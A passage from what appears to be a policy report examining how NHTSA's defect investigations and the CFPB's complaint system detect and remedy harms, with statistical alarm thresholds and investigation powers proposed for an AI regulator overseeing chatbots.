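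ODI was supposed to keep monitoring the problems it declined to investigate, but it did not track who was responsible for doing so, and half the advanced screeners treated "monitored" as another word for denied. Some said they needed more and more incidents to get a rejected problem reconsidered. A regulator can avoid this with fairly little effort by recording a reason for each refusal, the name of the person responsible for monitoring the problem, and a condition for reopening it, such as ten more complaints or one injury.

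### Scores that did not bind anyone

After reorganising in 2016, ODI adopted a more formal method. An investigator places a possible defect on a risk matrix, which rates it green, yellow or red according to its severity and frequency. The investigator also calculates an issue prioritisation score, which ranks the problem against others ODI is considering. High-interest problems and those rated red go to the division chief and then to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting of ODI's leaders. The director decides whether to open an investigation. On paper, this largely settles the old argument about root cause, because investigators do not have to identify one to use the matrix.

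NHTSA also considers whether a driver could notice the fault in time. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024), which compiles data on 628 investigations that NHTSA opened between 2009 and 2021, describes how the agency grades complaints. Staff judge how bad the harm could be and how easily a driver could detect the defect, and combine the two into a level from 1 to 5. Brakes that squeal as they wear give the driver a chance to have them repaired, but a faulty air bag may show no sign of trouble until a crash. According to the paper, NHTSA treats a level 5 complaint as cause for a preliminary evaluation and gathers more information about the rest before deciding.

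In practice, staff often left out the scores. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* reports that 74 of the 182 problems under review in September 2021, or 41%, had no prioritisation score. With so many missing, the scores could not show which problem was most urgent. The share of unscored problems ranged from 16% to 61% across divisions. Some of the unscored problems involved fires and fuel leaks.

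ODI's procedure defined a red rating as a problem that needs investigative action to resolve, but neither the procedure nor the managers required anyone to open an investigation. The auditors took the two highest-scoring problems from each of the five divisions and checked on them more than eight months later. ODI was still reviewing five of the ten, including three that were rated red, and had not opened an investigation. The problems were 771 days old on average.

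NHTSA objected that missing paperwork and missed deadlines do not show its safety work was inadequate, because it often persuades manufacturers to act before a formal investigation. The number of recalls supports that argument. But informal persuasion can fail without anyone noticing. In one case ODI decided not to investigate because it had talked to the manufacturer and assumed the company would soon act. Four months later, the company had done nothing and could not remember the conversation.

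More staff did not lead to more investigations either. ODI's main divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but ODI opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 a year from 2015 to 2017. Some of the extra staff may have improved informal work that these figures do not capture, but hiring alone evidently does not change how readily an agency investigates.

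By the time the auditors published their findings in 2023, NHTSA had revised its matrices and said it had acted on the recommendation to specify when an investigation should open. The safest rule for an AI regulator would be to require a decision by a fixed date whenever a problem is rated red. Officials could still decline to investigate, because a crude grid will sometimes be wrong, but they would have to sign a written explanation.

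### Tests without a base case

ODI also had statistical tests that could have found patterns its readers missed. In 2015 it ran four of them on the counts in early warning reports, and a text filter on field reports. One test checked for a rising trend in failures, and another measured how far a vehicle's counts were from the usual pattern. The statisticians consulted by the DOT Office of Inspector General thought using several tests was reasonable, but they found serious faults in how ODI ran them.

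The main fault was that ODI did not consistently establish a base case, meaning the results a test would give if no vehicle had a defect. A test that ranks 1,000 models by how unusual their complaints are will produce a top ten even if all the models are equally safe. Without a base case, ODI could not tell whether a high score pointed to a defect or to random variation.

ODI also did little out-of-sample testing, which checks whether a pattern found in one part of the data appears in the rest. It had done this for only one of its tests on counts, and only when it first adopted that test. It had not repeated such checks on the field report filter since 2009. ODI therefore had no regular way to tell whether a rule that fit old data closely reflected only chance patterns in those data.

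ODI also failed in simpler ways. The staff who interpreted the results told auditors that they had no background in statistics. One test gave different answers when rerun on the same data, which should not have happened, but managers did not consider this a problem. In 2012 General Motors began sending most of its documents in the .docx format, which the text filter could not read. ODI's staff did not notice until 2014 that the filter had skipped them. A daily count of files received and files processed would have revealed the gap almost at once.

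NHTSA has since modernised its software with a system, launched in 2020, that brings together complaints, early warning reports and records of possible defects. In late 2022, investigators still had to log into an older database for some material. The agency also has a trend analysis division and says outside experts have reviewed its processes. The software routes complaints and helps staff search for patterns, but people still read the complaints and decide what to pursue.

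### Whether complaints can predict recalls

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to get more information from the same complaints. *Text mining to decipher free-response consumer complaints* (*Human Factors*, 2014) used software to group narratives about similar problems and track each group over time. *Vehicle Consumer Complaint Reports Involving Severe Incidents* describes a search of 67,201 reports of injury or death for combinations of model and defect that appeared unusually often, using a method that discounts high ratios based on very few reports. Either study could help an investigator decide where to look, but neither shows that a recall would follow.

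Shi and colleagues tried to predict recalls. They observed that a few complaints out of many often set off a recall, so a system that gives every complaint equal weight may bury the useful ones. Their model learns topics from the words in complaints and in the recall statements that manufacturers later publish, then gives more weight to the complaints that best match the eventual statement. Compared with simpler methods, this weighting improved the prediction of recalls by about 14% and the identification of the recalled part by about 23%. In a handful of prominent cases, the model predicted the recall at least a year earlier than the comparison models.

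The result is encouraging, but a model trained on past recalls learns what manufacturers and NHTSA chose to recall. If ODI routinely ignored rust on old cars, the model would learn to treat complaints about rust as unimportant. It could help staff find more cases like those they already pursue, while hiding the kinds of defect they tend to miss. Shi and colleagues had no better data because nobody at NHTSA or the manufacturers had marked which complaints led to a recall. Recording those links would take an AI regulator little effort and provide much better training data.

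Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for unusual numbers of complaints and leaving recalls out of the calculation. Their system compares the complaints about a model's components with the norm across all vehicles, and raises an alarm when the difference persists over a 180-day window. When they tested it on General Motors cars recalled for faulty ignition switches, it flagged 19 of the 24 recalled models an average of 7.4 years before the recall.

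That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The 24 models appear to be those for which the system raised at least one relevant alarm, before or after the recall, so the total may leave out recalled models that it never flagged. The alarms also covered the whole electrical system, including lights and sensors. Jones and colleagues knew what they were looking for, so they narrowed the alarms down by searching the summaries for the word "ignition". An ODI screener in 2004 would have seen an alarm about electrical faults in one model among alarms about many others.

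The system produced 15,490 alarms from NHTSA complaints over about 29 years, or more than 500 a year. Jones and colleagues could not say how many were false, since many complaints concern faults that are annoying but safe, and many recalls happen without any surge in complaints. They rightly present the system only as a way to decide what experts should examine first.

They are also sceptical of earlier studies that report very accurate predictions. Some of those studies split their data at random into training and testing sets, so a model could learn from complaints filed in 2015 and then "predict" a recall in 2012. In a fair test, the model has to be trained on earlier years and predict later ones. A regulator buying software to screen complaints should ask for results from such a test, along with the number of false alarms per month.

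### Setting an alarm for an AI system

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and in a normal month the regulator receives two complaints about dangerous medical advice per million users. The regulator should then expect a baseline of 20 complaints a month. Even if the chatbot doesn't change, the number will vary, perhaps from 16 one month to 25 the next.

If people complain independently of one another, the number of complaints in a month follows a Poisson distribution. In a category where 20 are expected, the chance of 35 or more is about 0.15%, so an alarm set at 35 would rarely go off by chance. A regulator would watch many categories, such as wrong legal advice or failed payments. With 500 categories like this, it would get about 0.7 false alarms a month, or eight or nine a year, which a small team could check.

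A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but take far more staff time. At 30 complaints, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2.2% per category, or 11 false alarms a month. The regulator has to choose a threshold based on how many alarms its staff can properly investigate. ODI could not make that choice in 2015 because, without a base case, it did not know how many of its alarms were false.

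The threshold of 35 would still miss many real problems in their first month, and some harmless changes would set it off:

| What changes | Expected complaints | Chance of reaching 35 in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.15% |
| Failures per user rise by half | 30 | 20% |
| Failures per user double | 40 | 81% |
| Users grow from 10 million to 17.5 million | 35 | 52% |
| News coverage makes affected users 75% more likely to complain | 35 | 52% |

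A problem that raises failures by 50% has only a one in five chance of setting off the alarm in any given month, but about a three in four chance of setting it off at least once in six months. The regulator could also add up several months of complaints to make a modest but lasting rise easier to see. That works only if the chatbot stays the same for long enough.

As a system gains users, complaints rise and set off the alarm even though the system is no more dangerous per user. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about crash reports from automated vehicles, because a company whose vehicles drive more miles has more chances to crash. Recalculating the expected number of complaints every month from current usage fixes this, but the developer has to supply usage figures promptly. For a chatbot, the number of medical conversations would be a better measure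 of exposure than the number of users, since some people ask about their health every day and others never do.

News coverage is harder to correct for. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving incidents in a database built from media reports with the collisions that companies had to report to California's vehicle regulator. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays did not raise it much. Press coverage is evidently a poor guide to how often such vehicles crash. Complaints from people directly affected may follow the true rate more closely, but a surge just after a famous case still deserves some suspicion. Duplicate complaints about one event would also cause extra alarms, because they break the assumption that complaints are independent.

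When a product has fewer users, complaints must rise by a larger multiple before the regulator can rule out chance with the same confidence. If the chatbot had only one million users, the regulator would expect two complaints a month. It would have to set the alarm at eight, four times the expected number, to keep the chance of a false alarm near 0.1%. This is probably why Jones and colleagues' system flagged five of the GM models only after their recall. A developer with many small products, or a deployer with a few thousand users, could cause a great deal of harm without reaching a statistical threshold.

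### What the missing reports hide

A regulator cannot estimate how many people were harmed from the number of complaints unless it knows what share of affected people complain. Suppose it receives 35 complaints about medical advice instead of the expected 20. The 15 extra complaints represent about 1,500 extra events if 1% of affected people complain, but about 150 if 10% do. The regulator would respond quite differently to those two numbers.

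A regulator can use a second source to estimate the share of events that people report. Suppose investigators check a random sample of a chatbot's conversations, or a hospital's records, and find 200 people who received dangerous advice. If four of them had also complained to the regulator, the reported share is about 2%. With only four matches, this estimate is rough, and the true share could easily be 1% or 4%, but it is much better than assuming that people report every event.

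The share of harmed people who complain will differ between groups and kinds of harm. People are more likely to complain about a lost payment, which they can see on a statement, than about a slightly wrong dose that made them feel ill for a day. So a regulator should not rank problems by the number of complaints alone, because that would favour harms that are easy to notice and people who find it easy to write to a government agency.

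### Severe harm and a threshold of one

Statistical alarms are the wrong tool for deciding whether to investigate a death. If a new complaint about medical advice says that someone died after taking a dose the chatbot recommended, the monthly total rises from 20 to 21 and no alarm goes off. Waiting for a pattern would mean many more deaths before an investigation. If 10% of such deaths lead to a complaint, the first complaint arrives after about ten deaths on average, and the thirty-fifth after about 350. If only 1% do, the averages are about 100 and 3,500.

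For deaths, serious injuries and credible near misses of similar gravity, one report should therefore be enough to open an investigation. NHTSA's treatment of level 5 complaints is a partial precedent. NHTSA's lawyers also believed that the agency could force a recall by proving a fault's severity and root cause, without showing that it was frequent. A single failed part can be enough if engineers can show why it failed and that other cars have the same part.

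Regulators could manage to read every complaint that reports an injury or death. According to *Vehicle Consumer Complaint Reports Involving Severe Incidents*, these make up about 5% of NHTSA complaints. At the 2019 volume, that would be about 16 each working day, and only some would involve serious injuries. An AI channel could receive far more complaints than NHTSA does, but software can pick out possible cases of severe harm for people to read. The regulator should set that software to forward too many complaints rather than too few, because missing a severe case could lead to a death, while an unnecessary complaint takes only a few minutes to read.

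When the threshold is reached, a specialist should make quick checks before any formal investigation. They would contact the complainant, require the developer to preserve the logs, and find out which version of the system was in use. Many cases would end there, because the account was false or the system had little to do with the harm. NHTSA adopted a similar intermediate step by 2015, when it said it would notify manufacturers if a possible defect was very severe but the evidence did not yet justify an investigation.

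If an AI developer has kept the model and the conversation behind a complaint, investigators can submit the same question 1,000 times and count the dangerous answers. They cannot repeat a fatal car crash in this way to see how often the brakes fail. Three dangerous answers would suggest a failure rate of about 0.3% for that question, and testing small changes to the wording would show whether the problem is wider. The regulator could then estimate the danger from one complaint and a day of testing, without waiting for more people to be harmed and complain.

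## How vehicle investigations lead to recalls

When ODI opens an investigation, it usually has complaints and a suspected defect. The manufacturer has most of the other evidence, including how many vehicles contain the suspect part, how often dealers have replaced it and whether the design has changed. An investigation lets ODI obtain that evidence and press the manufacturer for a recall. NHTSA seldom has to order a recall, because manufacturers usually agree to one before the agency makes a formal finding.

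### The stages of an investigation

A new case normally starts as a preliminary evaluation. ODI publishes a short opening summary and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter asking for technical documents and any related complaints, claims and incidents. The manufacturer has about six weeks to reply, according to NHTSA slides on the process. ODI then works out how often the part fails and how much harm a failure could do. It can close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis.

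The engineering analysis adds evidence that isn't in the complaints or the company's files. ODI can test vehicles at NHTSA's research centre in Ohio, survey owners, and ask other manufacturers about similar parts in their own vehicles. In August 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of 135,551 Ford Focus, Fiesta and EcoSport vehicles after 355 reports of timing belt failure, which can suddenly cut the engine's power (Mion, 2026, *Some older Ford vehicles pose 'unreasonable' safety risks, regulators warn*).

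If ODI finds a defect and the manufacturer will not recall the vehicles, a panel of specialists from across NHTSA may review the case. NHTSA can then send a recall request letter. If the manufacturer still refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Justice Department can sue to enforce the order.

| Stage | What it adds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | The manufacturer's complaints, claims, warranty data and design changes | Recall, closure or upgrade |
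| Engineering analysis | Tests, owner surveys and data from other manufacturers | Recall, closure or a recall request |
| Recall request | A panel's review of all the evidence | Recall or refusal |
| Formal decision and order | A legal finding that a safety defect exists | Recall or a court case |

A manufacturer can end a defect investigation at any stage by announcing a recall that ODI considers adequate. NHTSA calls this an "influenced recall". It gets repairs to owners sooner than a legal fight would, but ODI may close the investigation before it has tested the problem's cause or extent for itself.

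ODI sometimes accepts less than a recall. It investigated Isuzu trucks that could move when their drivers were trying to stop them, and closed the case after Isuzu issued a service bulletin and notified owners.

### Petitions from the public

Anyone who thinks NHTSA has overlooked a defect can file a defect petition, which asks the agency to investigate. Unlike an ordinary complaint, a petition entitles the person to a decision within 120 days. If NHTSA grants the petition, ODI opens an investigation. If NHTSA denies it, the agency must publish its reasons within 45 days in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

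Petitions have led to investigations of faulty frame welds on Jeep Wranglers and of Honda Accords that could veer off course. ODI denied a petition about rust causing fuel tanks to come loose on older Isuzu and Honda vehicles, and another about reversing lights on the Porsche 911.

A petitioner doesn't need many complaints to prompt an evaluation. On 9 October 2026 ODI began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. A statistical alarm would probably miss a problem in a fleet that small.

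NHTSA has often missed its deadline for deciding petitions. It took 331 days to tell one petitioner that it was granting the petition, and 695 days to deny another. ODI staff told the auditors that denials took longer partly because leaders wanted time to word them tactfully. The right to petition would be more useful if a missed deadline had a consequence, such as automatically opening the case.

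### Rust, tailgates and seat belts

ODI publishes summaries, which it calls resumes, when it opens and when it closes an investigation. They show how the evidence grew in some fairly ordinary cases.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2018) for the opening of the Mazda 6 case lists 20 complaints of failed steering or suspension attachments, 16 of them from the previous 12 months. Five more owners had found severe rust before anything broke. Nobody had reported a crash or an injury, so the case rested on the rise in complaints and the potential danger of losing steering.

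By the time ODI closed the case less than six months later, it had 40 complaints of failures and Mazda had supplied another 13, according to NHTSA's closing *ODI Resume* (2018). Mazda also supplied 68 of the 98 reports of rust that had not yet caused a failure. The problem was concentrated in states that use a lot of road salt, where the combined rate of both kinds of report was 307.3 per 100,000 cars, against 2.8 elsewhere. Mazda recalled about 48,800 cars in the salt states, and ODI accepted that this covered the 2009 and 2010 models at risk.

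ODI had investigated only those two model years. Mazda extended the recall to cars from 2011 to 2013 (Mazda, 2019). Owners were also slow to get the repair. Mazda's *Recall Quarterly Report 18V-631* (2020) shows that by the third quarter of 2020, about 18 months after Mazda began notifying owners, dealers had fixed 23,330 of the 50,176 cars in the original recall, or 46%.

In October 2018, ODI opened an investigation of Ford's Super Duty pickup trucks after only five complaints. Owners said the power tailgate had opened while they were driving, which could drop cargo onto the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2019) explains that water could enter the wiring and short-circuit the latch release. Ford announced a recall in December 2019. ODI had 46 complaints by the end of the investigation, but it kept Ford's own count confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate that persuaded ODI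 and Ford.

In January 2021 ODI opened a recall query, which examines whether an existing recall covers the right vehicles and whether its remedy works. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021) lists 11 complaints about tailgates that opened after dealers had done the recall work. Ford told ODI that it could neither verify the complaints nor reproduce the fault, but it developed further changes. It offered them to owners in July 2022 through what it called a customer satisfaction programme, which does not carry the legal duties of a recall.

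ODI closed the query in January 2024. By then it had 39 complaints, none involving a truck with the new update, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the update worked, because the summary omits how many trucks had it. If few owners had accepted the update, ODI would expect few complaints about updated trucks even if the update did nothing.

In the third case, front seat belts on Jeep Grand Cherokees stayed slack because a plastic guide had cracked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2019) lists 18 complaints when the investigation opened. In response to the information request, Fiat Chrysler reported 285 complaints of its own and 1,431 possibly related warranty claims. It also confirmed that the Dodge Durango used the same guide and that the plastic had changed from nylon to another material in June 2013. Vehicles built during the suspect period had failure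 rates roughly two to four times as high as those built before or after it.

ODI still closed the case in May 2021 without a recall. NHTSA's closing *ODI Resume* (2021) gives the reasons: occupants could notice a loose belt, the failure rate was falling, and ODI knew of no injuries caused by the fault. Fiat Chrysler planned to extend the warranty instead.

The Mazdas were recalled and the Jeeps were not, although ODI had about 63 reports of failure per 100,000 vehicles under investigation for the Mazdas and about 67 for the Jeeps and Dodges. The main difference was that a driver can see a slack belt and often feed it back by hand, but may get no warning before a rusty mounting breaks. ODI's reasoning is defensible, but the lack of known injuries is the weakest part of it, because someone badly hurt in a crash may never learn that a slack belt made the injury worse.

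| Case | ODI complaints at opening | ODI complaints at close | Manufacturer complaints at close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda 6 sub-frames | 20 | 40 | 13 | Recall |
| Ford tailgates | 5 | 46 | Confidential | Recall |
| Ford tailgates after repair | 11 | 39 | None listed | Customer satisfaction programme |
| Jeep and Dodge seat belts | 18 | 78 | 285 | Extended warranty |

In all four cases, ODI's own count at least doubled after it opened the investigation. Some of the increase probably came from further failures and some from owners who heard about the investigation. An agency that waited for the final count before opening an investigation might never reach that count.

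### When nobody can confirm the injuries

A much larger case ended without a recall in February 2026. Fiat Chrysler's active head restraints are designed to spring forward when another vehicle hits the car from behind, but some did so without a crash and struck the occupant's head. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in September 2019 with 128 complaints and 13 alleged injuries. By the end of the investigation, it had 8,770 reports, including 751 incidents with alleged injuries, across nearly 7.4 million vehicles.

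ODI could not confirm that any of these injuries was serious. According to NHTSA's closing *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators contacted 63 of the people who had complained to Fiat Chrysler. Twelve replied. Only one responded to a request for medical records, and that person's lawyers sent a summary that mentioned neck injuries going back to the 1990s. ODI also contacted 100 people who had complained to the agency, with little more success. It cited research suggesting that the restraints were unlikely to cause serious injury, and closed the case with a ten-year extended warranty.

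The research gives ODI a reason for its decision that does not depend on the missing records. But six and a half years is a long time for a first-stage investigation, and people and records become harder to find over time. A regulator should ask for permission to see medical records when it first receives a complaint of serious injury. Asking early would matter in AI cases too, since someone who alleges harm from a chatbot's medical advice may delete the conversation within weeks.

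### The gap between complaints and recalls

Most vehicle recalls begin without a formal investigation, so NHTSA's counts of complaints, investigations and recalls are not stages of a single process. In 2019, there were 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 needed further review, along with 88 investigations and 966 recalls. Even if each investigation had produced one recall that year, investigations would have accounted for only about 9% of the recalls.

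The 88 investigations may not all have been new. The Inspector General's 2023 audit describes ODI as having opened 88, but NHTSA reports that it opened 37 in 2019 and continued work on others. The auditors found only 69 in ODI's records for 2018 and 2019 combined, which fits the lower figure better. The recall total also includes vehicles and equipment that failed federal safety standards, and another NHTSA office investigates those failures.

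Complaints may still have caused many recalls. A complaint might lead ODI to raise a problem at a regular meeting with a manufacturer, which then recalls the vehicles before an investigation opens. Or the manufacturer might find the fault in its own warranty claims without ever looking at NHTSA's complaints. Both recalls would look the same in the annual total. A recall in 2019 may also have followed complaints from several years earlier.

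Better evidence may already exist in manufacturers' safety defect reports to NHTSA, which must include how and when the manufacturer identified the defect. A researcher could read a random sample of these reports and count how many mention complaints, though companies may prefer to credit their own engineers. An AI regulator could ask developers to list every source that contributed to a decision to fix a fault, with the date each one reached them.

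### How long investigations take

The Inspector General's auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 missed ODI's targets. Preliminary evaluations were open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still open when the auditors calculated these averages, so the final averages would be higher.

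Eight cases from 2021 are poor evidence that ODI had sped up. They looked faster, with preliminary evaluations averaging 296 days, but half of the cases were still open, and the auditors had chosen all eight by judgement instead of at random.

Staff blamed the delays on limited resources, layers of approval and slow correspondence with manufacturers, which often asked for more time. NHTSA replied that an open case does not always mean an unfixed defect, since it may keep a case open to check a recall. The Mazda case partly supports this, because Mazda reported the defect 116 days after ODI opened the investigation, within the target, though ODI did not close the case until day 165. But Ford took 418 days to report its tailgate defect, and checking a recall does not explain that delay.

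NHTSA told the auditors in 2023 that it had revised its targets to eight and 18 months. Longer targets are more realistic, but meeting them would not prove that owners get repairs any sooner. A regulator should also publish the time from the first credible report to the start of the remedy, and from then until most users have it.

### Agreements without a record

ODI's informal dealings with manufacturers can save months, and NHTSA credits them with earlier recalls. They can also lead to disputes about what the parties agreed. ODI managers let investigators decide whether to document their conversations with manufacturers. The auditors found no record of an April 2019 meeting about an open investigation. In another case, an investigator's only record of quarterly meetings was handwritten notes that colleagues could not see, and the manufacturer took no action.

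ODI sometimes accepted less evidence than it had requested in these exchanges. It asked one manufacturer for its assessment of an alleged defect and for details of changes to the part's design and materials. After a verbal agreement with ODI, the company sent only production figures, warranty claims and customer complaints. The company had already started a recall, but ODI had less evidence to judge whether the recall covered every vehicle with the defect.

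ODI gave another manufacturer three months to get more vehicles repaired under a service bulletin before it would consider further action. ODI's procedures did not require it to tell owners about a possible problem at that stage, and it had no standard for how many repairs would be enough. ODI eventually opened an investigation, and *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* concludes that the informal approach delayed the recall.

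The auditors recommended a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers. NHTSA refused, arguing that investigators needed flexibility, but agreed to document the outcomes. But if the file contains only the final agreement, nobody can tell what evidence ODI gave up to get it. A dated note of each request, promise and deadline would take a few minutes and still leave investigators free to bargain.

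### Fewer staff since 2025

NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, about 30% below its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Burnett reported in Automotive World in 2025 that departures under the Trump administration's financial incentive programmes were reducing the agency's staff from 772 to 555. The administration also requested a budget cut for 2026, and Congress gave the agency $23 million less than the request.

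These figures cover all of NHTSA, and ODI may have lost a larger or smaller share of its staff. The Transportation Secretary said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). At the time, NHTSA was investigating driver assistance and self-driving systems from Tesla, Waymo and others, work that requires scarce technical skills.

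Foley & Lardner, a law firm, counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025, which suggests that the cuts did not stop new work. That count is hard to compare with ODI's earlier totals of preliminary evaluations because it includes upgrades and possibly other types of investigation. The number of openings barely changed when ODI was hiring, so it may not reflect gains or losses in capacity. The first sign of a shortage of investigators would probably be that cases take longer.

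### From a signal to a remedy for AI

An AI regulator would need the power to order a remedy, even if it rarely used that power. Manufacturers negotiate with ODI knowing that a formal order and a lawsuit could follow. If a regulator could only make requests, a developer would have much less reason to withdraw a profitable feature.

The regulator should be able to demand evidence from a developer before opening a formal investigation, and to impose a daily penalty if the developer misses a fixed deadline. It would need related complaints the developer has received, usage figures, internal tests and a list of changes to the system. It should be able to put the same questions to competing developers, as ODI does with carmakers. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 0.3% of test conversations, the regulator should find out whether competing chatbots do so in 0.03% or 3%.

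The regulator also needs the right to test the system. Ford could not reproduce the faults its customers described, and an AI developer could have the same problem after changing its model. The first information request should therefore require the developer to preserve the version under investigation and give investigators access to it. If a deployer added its own instructions or search tools, the regulator would need access to those too.

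The regulator could not wait eight months for a preliminary evaluation before acting on some harms. When evidence suggests a risk of death or serious injury, it should be able to order a temporary warning or make the developer switch off a particular function. Such an order could badly damage a company whose product turns out to be safe, so it should expire within weeks unless a court extends it.

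The final order should specify a test the fix must pass, because a lack of new complaints may only mean that few people have the fix or that few have complained. The regulator should repeat the test after later updates, since a change made for another reason could bring the fault back. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often correct it for everyone at once. Where deployers run their own copies, the developer should have to notify them and report how many have installed the fix. Otherwise many copies could go unrepaired, as happened with the recalled Mazdas. Dealers had not fixed more than half of those cars 18 months after the first notices.

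## How finance complaints lead to answers, examinations and enforcement

Unlike NHTSA's process, the CFPB's centres on the company's reply. Companies nearly always reply on time, but they may refuse everything the customer asked for. How often they grant a request varies with the product and the customer. Judging by the credit bureaus since 2025, it also depends on whether companies expect the regulator to act against them.

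### Fifteen days or sixty

The CFPB does not send every complaint to a company. It reports that it referred 3% of the complaints it received in 2025 to other regulators and found 7% not actionable. It refers complaints about companies that another regulator mainly oversees. For example, a complaint about a phone company collecting its own unpaid bills may go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

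A company usually has 15 days to reply from the day the CFPB sends it a complaint. If it needs longer, it should send an interim explanation within those 15 days and a final response within 60 days of the day the complaint was sent. Companies met these deadlines for 99.6% of complaints in 2025. Student loans were the main exception, with 31% of complaints getting no timely response. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026) reports a late response rate of about 20% for private student loans, double the rate in 2023 to 2024.

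The CFPB also expects the company's reply to address every issue the customer raised and include the relevant documents. The customer then has 60 days to comment on the reply in an optional survey, which the company can read. The survey is not an appeal, and most people skip it. Customers filled it in for about 22% of the student loan complaints that companies closed with an explanation or relief, too few to show how satisfied the rest were.

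### What "closed with relief" proves

The three main outcomes are formally called "closed with monetary relief", "closed with non-monetary relief" and "closed with explanation". For either kind of relief, the company has to report help that someone could verify, such as a refund or an end to a debt collector's calls.

The results differ enormously between products:

| Product, 2025 | Money | Other relief | Explanation only | No timely response |
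|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid card | 14% | 7% | 71% | 5% |
| Credit card | 12% | 19% | 63% | Under 1% |
| Mortgage | 2% | 3% | 91% | 1% |
| Debt collection | Under 1% | 23% | 66% | 3% |
| Credit or consumer reporting | Under 1% | 40% | 51% | Under 1% |
| Student loan | Under 1% | 1% | 66% | 31% |

An average across all products is a poor measure of banks or lenders, because 88% of complaints in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reporting. Most of those complaints were about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell credit reports to lenders, landlords and employers.

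A closure with relief is reasonable evidence that the complaint got the customer something. It doesn't prove that the company was at fault, since a bank may refund a $35 fee to keep a customer happy. It also doesn't prove that the customer got everything they asked for, or that the bank refunded others it had charged the same way. A closure with an explanation doesn't prove that the complaint was wrong.

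Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, complained to the CFPB in June 2025 about a $240,000 student loan on her credit report. The loan was her ex-husband's, and its account manager had confirmed that she was not responsible for it. According to ProPublica, all three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. She sued them in January 2026.

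Companies can also return a complaint without a substantive answer, for example if they suspect fraud or believe an unauthorised third party sent it. They returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud in 2025, and one credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90% of them. The CFPB leaves such complaints out of its public database, so one company's decisions kept over 420,000 complaints out of it. Some may well have been fraudulent, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee had previously found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns.

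On 24 June 2026 the CFPB acknowledged that companies had been using different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief" (Orrick, *CFPB announces changes to address 'flaws' in consumer complaint system*, 2026). If one credit bureau counted any update to a credit report as relief and another counted only the correction the customer wanted, their relief rates would not be comparable. The agency issued a new manual standardising how companies use the closure categories, and it is considering further categories for complaints that companies return unanswered. Standard definitions should make future comparisons fairer, but a bureau's relief rate may now rise or fall just because it has changed what it counts.

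### Checking a sample of the replies

A regulator that relies on companies to classify their own answers has to check some of them. In *The CFPB Effectively Monitors Consumer Complaints but Can Enhance Certain Processes* (2024), the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, which also oversees the CFPB, examined how the bureau did this from 2019 to 2022. It found that CFPB reviewers gave priority to companies with at least 200 complaints a year. They drew a random sample of each company's complaints and judged whether the replies were timely, complete and in the right category. A second team then checked a sample of the reviewers' work.

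If a company had 10,000 complaints, reviewers would read about 370 replies, enough to estimate the share of good replies to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. For a company with two million complaints, they would need to read only about 384. Such small samples let the CFPB extend its reviews while complaints rose almost fivefold between 2019 and 2023, even though its complaint staff fell from 167 in 2018 to 125 in 2023.

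Samples of this size often miss rare faults. If a company mishandled one complaint in 1,000, a sample of 384 would have only about a one in three chance of including a mishandled one. If the company had received two million complaints, the fault would affect 2,000 people. A regulator should therefore take a separate, larger sample of the complaints that allege the worst harm.

People who review companies' replies also see little of the work behind them. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) describes a search for credit bureau replies that were identical or nearly identical to replies sent to other people, including texts that a bureau had used more than 1,000 times. A standard reply may be adequate for a standard problem, but the regulator has to inspect the company's procedures to find out whether anyone looked at the customer's documents before sending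 it.

### Complaints and court cases

The CFPB's *Four million complaints* describes complaints as showing where the agency might need to focus supervision and enforcement. A company with a sudden rise in complaints about overdraft fees is an obvious candidate for an examination, and examiners can look up the accounts those complaints concern. State officials can use complaints in the same way. Adam Rust, director of financial services at the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, describes the system as an early warning for state attorneys general (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

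It is harder to show that complaints to the CFPB started a particular case. The agency's actions against the credit bureaus are a natural place to look for evidence, because the bureaus attract more complaints than any other companies.

In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million under a CFPB consent order about its handling of disputes, the requests people send to a credit bureau to correct their reports. It did not admit or deny the CFPB's findings. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. It typically reduced a person's explanation to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short, garbled note, and sent these to the lender. The lender replied with a two-digit code, which Equifax accepted without review in the vast majority of cases. Its agents did not look at most of the documents people uploaded, although company policy required them to.

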